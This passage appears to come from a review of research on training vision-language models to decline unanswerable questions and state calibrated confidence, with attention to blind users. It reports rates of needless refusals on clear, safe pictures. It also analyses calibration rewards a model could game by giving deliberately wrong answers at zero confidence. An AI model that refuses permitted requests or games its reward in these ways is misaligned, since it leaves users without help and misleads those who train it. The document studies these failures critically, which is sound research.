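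HumblePRM is a version of Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion weights. Reddy and colleagues used it to train a VLM with 2 billion weights. They first fine-tuned the VLM on 1,000 traces to teach it the three-step format, then used reinforcement learning on 2,500 other picture-request pairs. The VLM produced four outputs per pair, and HumblePRM's marks for the steps in each output served as the reward. An output in the wrong format received a reward of zero.

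For comparison, they trained another reward model on the same traces, starting from the same small Qwen model, but with only one label per trace, for the final response. They then used its rewards to train a second copy of the VLM. Any consistent difference between the two copies should therefore come from rewarding the separate steps, though with only one training run for each, luck could also explain a difference.

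The next table includes Gemma 4 E4B, a larger model from Google, which Reddy and colleagues trained with the same reward models. All figures are percentages. The last column comes from the main test, in which a reply was correct only if the model declined because the picture was ambiguous.

| Model and reward | Ambiguous pictures declined | Clear, safe pictures declined | Correct on the main test |
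|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 21.8 | 0.26 | 48.66 |
| Qwen, response only | 72.5 | 11.7 | 48.34 |
| Qwen, HumblePRM | 91.1 | 4.84 | 61.55 |
| Gemma, original | 12.1 | 0.17 | 58.97 |
| Gemma, response only | 28.5 | 1.25 | 55.42 |
| Gemma, HumblePRM | 38.8 | 1.76 | 63.59 |

For Qwen, HumblePRM did better than the reward for the response alone on all three measures, with more correct refusals and fewer than half as many needless ones. For Gemma, it increased both correct and needless refusals, but more than 60% of the ambiguous pictures still got a helpful response. Gemma's gain of less than five points on its main test barely exceeds the margin of error for 931 questions.

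The two measures of abstention give different estimates of how much the training helped. The original Qwen model declined to answer for 21.8% of the ambiguous pictures by one measure and 48.66% by the other. GPT-5.4 judged the replies for both measures, but with different instructions, and Reddy and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly. Rewarding only the response raised Qwen's abstention by about 50 points on one measure and left it unchanged on the other. The rise from 21.8% to 91.1% therefore depends heavily on how GPT-5.4 classified the replies, and the 13-point rise on the main test is the safer estimate.

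GPT-5.4 also helped choose the test pictures, though only those that two other models agreed were ambiguous. No human checked the labels or judgements. The test pictures came from a different collection from the training pictures, so the results are some evidence of transfer, but image generators made both sets.

The requests also differ from most of what blind people ask. Reddy and colleagues deliberately wrote them to ask for instructions, such as how to store an object, rather than to identify it. A blind user who photographs some pills often wants to know what they are. If a tin's label faces away from the camera, the picture lacks the answer but doesn't suggest any danger. The low rate of needless refusals was measured on clear, safe pictures, so the rate may be higher for blurred but readable labels.

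### Steering the model without retraining it

Developers can also use activation steering to make a model decline more often. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) did this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were more active when the model correctly chose "Unanswerable", and others that were more active when it correctly answered.

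To find these features, they used 5,000 answerable questions and 20,000 unanswerable ones. They made the unanswerable questions by pairing a question with the wrong picture, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or removing the correct answer from a list of options. They then changed the model's activations h to

h + g × α × (a − c)

where a combines the directions of three features linked to abstention, c combines three linked to answering, and α sets the strength. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the abstention features are already active. This limits the push towards refusing on questions that seem answerable.

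On UNK-VQA, steering raised the share of unanswerable questions that LLaVA 1.6 correctly declined from 33.2% to 50.3%, but lowered the share of answerable questions it got right from 37.5% to 31.5%. Instructing the model to decline when necessary raised correct refusals to 93.8%, but right answers fell to 6.1%. Steering was more selective, although the model answered poorly even without it. A simpler version of steering that didn't use the autoencoder did almost as well, with 45.2% correct refusals and 33.1% right answers.

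MM-UPD gives a stricter test because it pairs each unanswerable question with an answerable one, and the model must handle both correctly. The table shows the percentage of pairs the model got right. In the confidence method, the model declines when its confidence falls below a cut-off. The figures for this method are the best among six ways of measuring confidence.

| Why the question is unanswerable | Original | Instruction | Confidence | Dr. No |
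|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right option is missing | 24.6 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 30.2 |
| The options don't fit the question | 37.2 | 50.5 | 49.4 | 45.5 |
| The question doesn't fit the picture | 53.4 | 52.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 |

Dr. No was best only when the question didn't fit the picture. It was weakest when the right option was missing, even though its source questions included such cases. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that in these cases the picture and question still point to a plausible answer, so the model has to check whether that answer is among the options.

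A blind user might, for example, hold up a carton of soup and ask, "Is this milk or orange juice?" The model needs to reject both options. When it can write its own answer, the weakness matters less because it can also name the soup. But all these tests listed an option for declining, and a model that can select that option may still not decline when none is listed.

The method adds only about 1% to running time, but it needs access to the model's activations and a suitable autoencoder. Hasanov and colleagues used separate validation questions to choose different layers and strengths for the two visual benchmarks. Developers of an assistive app would need to find settings that work across all the ways a photograph can fail.

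### A missing image and a missing detail

Commercial developers have made large gains on the simplest kind of missing evidence. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported a test that asked questions about images after the images had been removed. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The two models differ in many ways, so the result doesn't show which part of the training caused the improvement.

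The improvement could help when an app fails to upload a photograph, but it doesn't extend to incomplete pictures. In Pramono and colleagues' tests on video, GPT-5 declined only about 10% of the questions whose answers the video didn't show, for instance because a wall hid the outcome. To detect a missing detail, a model has to consider what the question requires, which isn't necessary for detecting a missing image.

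## Can a model be trained to say how sure it is?

Training can bring a model's stated confidence much closer to its accuracy, especially on questions like those in the training set. The best results with images come mainly from mathematics and science problems, and there is little evidence about photographs taken by blind people. Even when stated confidence matches accuracy on average, it may be a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

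A model that refuses to answer below a fixed level of confidence applies the same standard of caution to everyone. If it declines whenever it is less than 80% sure, someone sorting socks loses answers they would have acted on, while someone reading a medicine label still gets some that are too risky. If the model instead answers and adds "75% sure", each user can decide whether to rely on the answer.

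Stated confidence can't replace refusals entirely, because a number doesn't tell the user what is missing from the picture.

### Measuring stated confidence

Suppose a model answers 20 questions and states one of three levels of confidence each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 70% | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 25% |

To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort the answers into bands of similar confidence, usually ten. They take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Here the result is

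calibration error = (10/20 × 0.15) + (6/20 × 0.20) + (4/20 × 0.05) = 0.145

The Brier score instead compares confidence with the outcome of each answer. If q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then over N answers

Brier score = Σ(q − a)² / N

A right answer at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The 20 answers have a Brier score of 0.216. Lower is better on both measures.

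A second model might give the same answers but state 60% every time. Since 12 of the 20 are right, its calibration error is zero, but its Brier score is worse than the first model's, at 0.24. AUROC, used earlier for probes, measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 0.74 for the first model and 0.5, or chance, for the second.

Calibration also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of sharp photographs right and 40% of blurred ones. If a fifth of the test photographs are blurred, it is right 80% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated on that test if it always stated 80% confidence. A user whose photographs are mostly blurred would hear the same 80% but get far more wrong answers.

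### A reward for honest confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a right answer. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = a − (q − a)²

If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

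The average score is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% scores 0.09 on average, while stating 90% scores −0.27. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading would give an average of 0.3 in both cases, so exaggerating would not lower the model's score.

When the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other calibration rewards lack this property. If the reward were only −(q − a)², a model could earn the maximum of zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

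A logarithmic penalty has the same flaw even when a right answer earns an extra point. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, less than the zero a deliberately wrong answer would earn. The Brier penalty avoids this because it never exceeds 1.

Because the reward depends on whether the model's answer is right, it could in principle teach the model about gaps in its own knowledge as well as gaps in the evidence.

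### Results with text

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both from two-thirds of the examples. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, on subjects including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Model | HotpotQA, % right | HotpotQA, calibration error | Other collections, % right | Other collections, calibration error |
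|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other collections, it halved the original model's calibration error to an average of 21 points, which is still large.

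RLCR's confidence was about right on average, with a calibration error of 0.03, but it separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69. A model can have a low calibration error without separating them at all. If it was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1%, it would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.235, only a little worse than RLCR's 0.21.

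The reward mattered more than the prompt. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was only 0.09 even when it was told to skip this analysis. Skipping it also cut the model's output by more than half, which would help someone waiting for an answer.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* uses a theoretical analysis to argue that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration, and proposes separating the two objectives. The conflict was small in the RLCR experiments, where adding the calibration reward lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on HotpotQA and by 0.2 points in a separate experiment on mathematics.

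One variant did clearly trade accuracy for better calibration. The researchers trained it on 500 written analyses of uncertainty before reinforcement learning on mathematics. On unfamiliar questions, its calibration error was lower than that of plain RLCR (0.18 compared with 0.25), but so was its accuracy (43.8% compared with 50.9%). The researchers suspect that the extra training made the model lose some of what it had learned earlier.

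### Separating what the model saw from how it reasoned

With a picture, a wrong answer can come from misreading the image or from faulty reasoning about it. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained VLMs to state a separate confidence for each. The model describes the picture, reasons about it and answers, then gives two scores from 0 to 10. After scaling these to lie between 0 and 1, with v for what it saw and r for its reasoning, the overall confidence is

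c = 2vr / (v + r)

This stays close to the lower score, so sound reasoning can't make up for a badly misread picture. If v is 0.2 and r is 1, c is 0.33, while an ordinary average would be 0.6.

Nobody had labelled whether the model's descriptions were correct, so Xiao and colleagues needed a substitute. They masked 80% of each picture and measured how much the model's token probabilities for its description changed. If they barely change, the description probably relies on what such pictures usually show. The researchers also measured how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens, as a sign of hesitation. They combined the two measurements into an estimate s between 0 and 1, which is high when masking changes a lot and the model hesitates little. The reward is

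reward = a − 2(c − a)² − 0.4(v − s)²

After a wrong answer, training also penalises the parts of the description with low visual certainty slightly more.

The weight of 2 weakens the incentive to answer correctly. Leaving aside the last term, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, scores −0.12 on average (0.3 − 2 × 0.21), while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0. Accuracy rose in the experiments, so the models evidently didn't give deliberately wrong answers widely, but developers who copy these weights should check for such answers on hard questions.

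Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and tested on 13 benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. The table shows average results for Qwen3-VL with 4 billion weights as parts of the method are added one at a time.

| Training | % right | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| RLCR | 70.4 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| RLCR with two scores | 70.1 | 0.682 | 0.164 |
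| Adding the reward for visual confidence | 71.5 | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Adding the extra penalty (full method) | 72.7 | 0.763 | 0.098 |

The improvement came from giving the visual score its own training signal, since asking for two scores made almost no difference by itself. RLCR was the strongest of the ten existing methods tested for comparison. The full method also worked on an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, where calibration error fell from 0.401 to 0.071, and it beat RLCR on InternVL3.5, a model from another family.

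By contrast, training barely changed calibration on A-OKVQA, which asks commonsense questions about pictured scenes and is probably the closest of the 13 benchmarks to everyday use. The paper highlights a drop in calibration error from 0.112 to 0.017, but 0.112 is the error of the best competing method. Before this training, the 4-billion-weight model already had an error of 0.022. The larger model's error went from 0.057 to 0.059. Training did improve AUROC for both models, so their confidence became a better guide to which answers were wrong.

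The estimate s is also only a rough guide to whether a description is correct. On 1,500 descriptions judged by Gemini 3 Pro, it separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746. During training, Xiao and colleagues scaled s relative to the other examples in the same batch, so a typical picture in a batch of poor photographs would get about the same target as a typical picture in a batch of clear ones.

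In another test, the researchers removed the pictures from a set of mathematics problems. The original model's average confidence fell from 0.926 to 0.698, so it remained fairly confident without them. RLCR's fell from 0.937 to 0.532, and the full method's from 0.834 to 0.218. This is a large improvement, but training had explicitly compared whole pictures with heavily masked ones. The test doesn't show whether confidence would fall when a thumb covers only the use-by date.

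A low visual score could prompt a blind user to take another photograph, but it doesn't distinguish a photograph that lacks the needed information from a model that lacks the knowledge to interpret it. A model that can't read Braille should give a low visual score even to a sharp photograph of it. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* reports that some participants blamed their own camera work for the model's errors, and a low score in such cases might lead them to do so even more.

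### Turning confidence into a decision

An app can withhold any answer for which the model's stated confidence is below a threshold. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, without extra training. The model saw up to 18 frames from a video, chose one of five answers and stated its confidence. Ortiz asked 300 questions and varied the threshold.

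The first four columns below show Ortiz's percentages as counts. The last two apply the earlier rule for when an answer is worth the risk, with the same penalties for a wrong answer, 0.5 for the socks and 9 for the medicine.

| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Value for socks | Value for medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 226 | 70 | 4 | 191 | −404 |
| 0.71 | 173 | 18 | 109 | 164 | 11 |
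| 0.92 | 51 | 1 | 248 | 50.5 | 42 |

The best threshold depends on the stakes, even though the model and its answers are the same in every row. The value for medicine at the strictest threshold is uncertain because it depends on a single error among 52 answers.

Higher thresholds also remove many correct answers. A threshold of 0.71 withheld 105 more answers than no threshold, and 53 of those were correct. The error rate fell from 23.6% to 9.4%, but the share of questions answered fell from 98.7% to 63.7%.

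The model also often gave round confidence scores such as 0.7 and 0.9, which limits how finely a user could adjust the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.63 to 0.71 removed 72 answers, but raising it further to 0.83 removed only two.

### When the video shows less

Ortiz then reduced the evidence to six frames per video. With no threshold, the error rate rose from 23.6% to 27.4%. With a threshold of 0.71, it stayed at about 9%, but the model answered only 53.7% of the questions. Its median confidence was 0.9 both before and after the reduction, and Ortiz concluded that the model doesn't detect when it lacks evidence.

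That conclusion is stronger than the results support. As Ortiz acknowledges, removing two-thirds of the frames doesn't remove two-thirds of the useful information. Accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points and average confidence by 3.2, so confidence fell roughly in line with accuracy. In the paper's main example of overconfidence, the model answered a question about two dogs wrongly with a confidence of 0.70, which the 0.71 threshold would have caught.

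For questions about what a video shows, such as who or what appears in it, the model answered 81% in both conditions at the 0.71 threshold, but its error rate rose from 7.4% to 13.6%. The increase is only about five errors in 81 answers and could be chance, but it is still worrying because these questions are the closest to what blind users ask.

Confidence taken from token probabilities changed even less. When Ortiz used six frames from only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of the chosen answer fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

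### Poor photographs and unclear questions

Uncertainty can come from the photograph, the question or the way they fit together. In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 572 VizWiz examples to test whether uncertainty scores respond to each source. The examples include blurred or otherwise flawed photographs, vague or subjective questions, and mismatches between photograph and question. Most mismatches are ambiguous references, as when someone asks about "the bottle" and the photograph shows two. The researchers compared each group with clear photographs and questions.

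Most of the measures tested were scores calculated from a model's replies or token probabilities, not confidence stated to a user. Semantic entropy, which compares sampled replies, was one of the better scores. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.81 for poor photographs, 0.83 for unclear questions and 0.75 for mismatches. Mismatches were the hardest to detect for eight of the nine models.

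BICR, a trained detector, had a sharper weakness on mismatches. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it scored only 0.54 for them, compared with 0.90 for poor photographs and 0.89 for unclear questions. None of these tests measured whether a score can distinguish between these sources of uncertainty, which an app would need to do to choose between requesting another photo and asking which bottle the user means.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether editing pictures and questions would raise the scores. They counted the combinations of model, score and edit in which the score rose more often than chance variation between samples would explain. This was true of 117 of 168 combinations for edited pictures, 61 of 120 for edited questions and 16 of 40 for mismatches. GPT-4o wrote the mismatches and no human checked them, so some may not have created real ambiguity. The scores of two models did respond when the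 researchers edited questions about simple drawn scenes so that several objects definitely fitted the description.

Sometimes an edit made a model's correct answer wrong. The change in the model's uncertainty score weakly predicted when this happened, with a median AUROC of 0.60. The score after the edit was a better predictor, at 0.69, but would still miss many errors.

Some scores may also work because they reflect something simpler than uncertainty. For Gemma 4 12B, answer length alone identified poor photographs with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. Gemma had declined to answer for 71% of these photographs, and refusals probably differ in length from ordinary answers. A user who has already heard a refusal learns little more from the score.

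Gemini 3.8 Flash declined to answer for 51% of the poor photographs and 1% of the clear ones. In He and Chen's test, the same model declined a much smaller share of the unanswerable questions. The two tests used different prompts and questions, but the gap may mean that models detect a bad photograph more readily than a missing detail in a good one.

### How blind users respond to signs of doubt

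An accurate confidence level helps only if people use it well. Participants in *Misfitting With AI* had mixed views on confidence levels, but some thought them essential in apps like Be My AI, whose humanlike tone might encourage too much trust. A single number also suits a long description poorly, because a listener who hears "80% sure" can't tell which claims to doubt.

Differences between several descriptions of the same image can point to doubtful claims. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* tested this with 15 blind participants, some of whom had light perception. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each described nine difficult pictures three times, which gave nine descriptions per picture. For each picture, participants got one description, all nine descriptions, or a combined version that pointed out where they differed.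 They had up to four minutes to identify claims that were wrong, speculative or matters of opinion.

| Format | Claims flagged per picture | Wrong or speculative claims correctly flagged | False alarms | Rated reliability, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| Nine descriptions | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Combined version | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

The combined version helped people find about five times as many wrong or speculative claims as a single description did. False alarms also rose, but by much less. Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred some form of variation to a single description.

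The lower ratings were appropriate for these pictures, which the researchers chose because models were likely to disagree about them. The study doesn't show whether people would keep trusting good descriptions of easy pictures. The participants also knew their task was to find unreliable claims, whereas few people would normally spend four minutes checking a description of a living room.

The researchers' prototype could show agreement among descriptions as a percentage, which is easy to mistake for the probability that a claim is true. In one example, a table top was "marble (56%) or glass (33%) or wood (11%)". The 56% means that five of the nine descriptions mentioned marble. If all three models mistook patterned plastic for marble, the listener would hear 100%. The default setting instead gave the number of descriptions from each model that supported a claim, which makes it clearer that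 the figure is a count.
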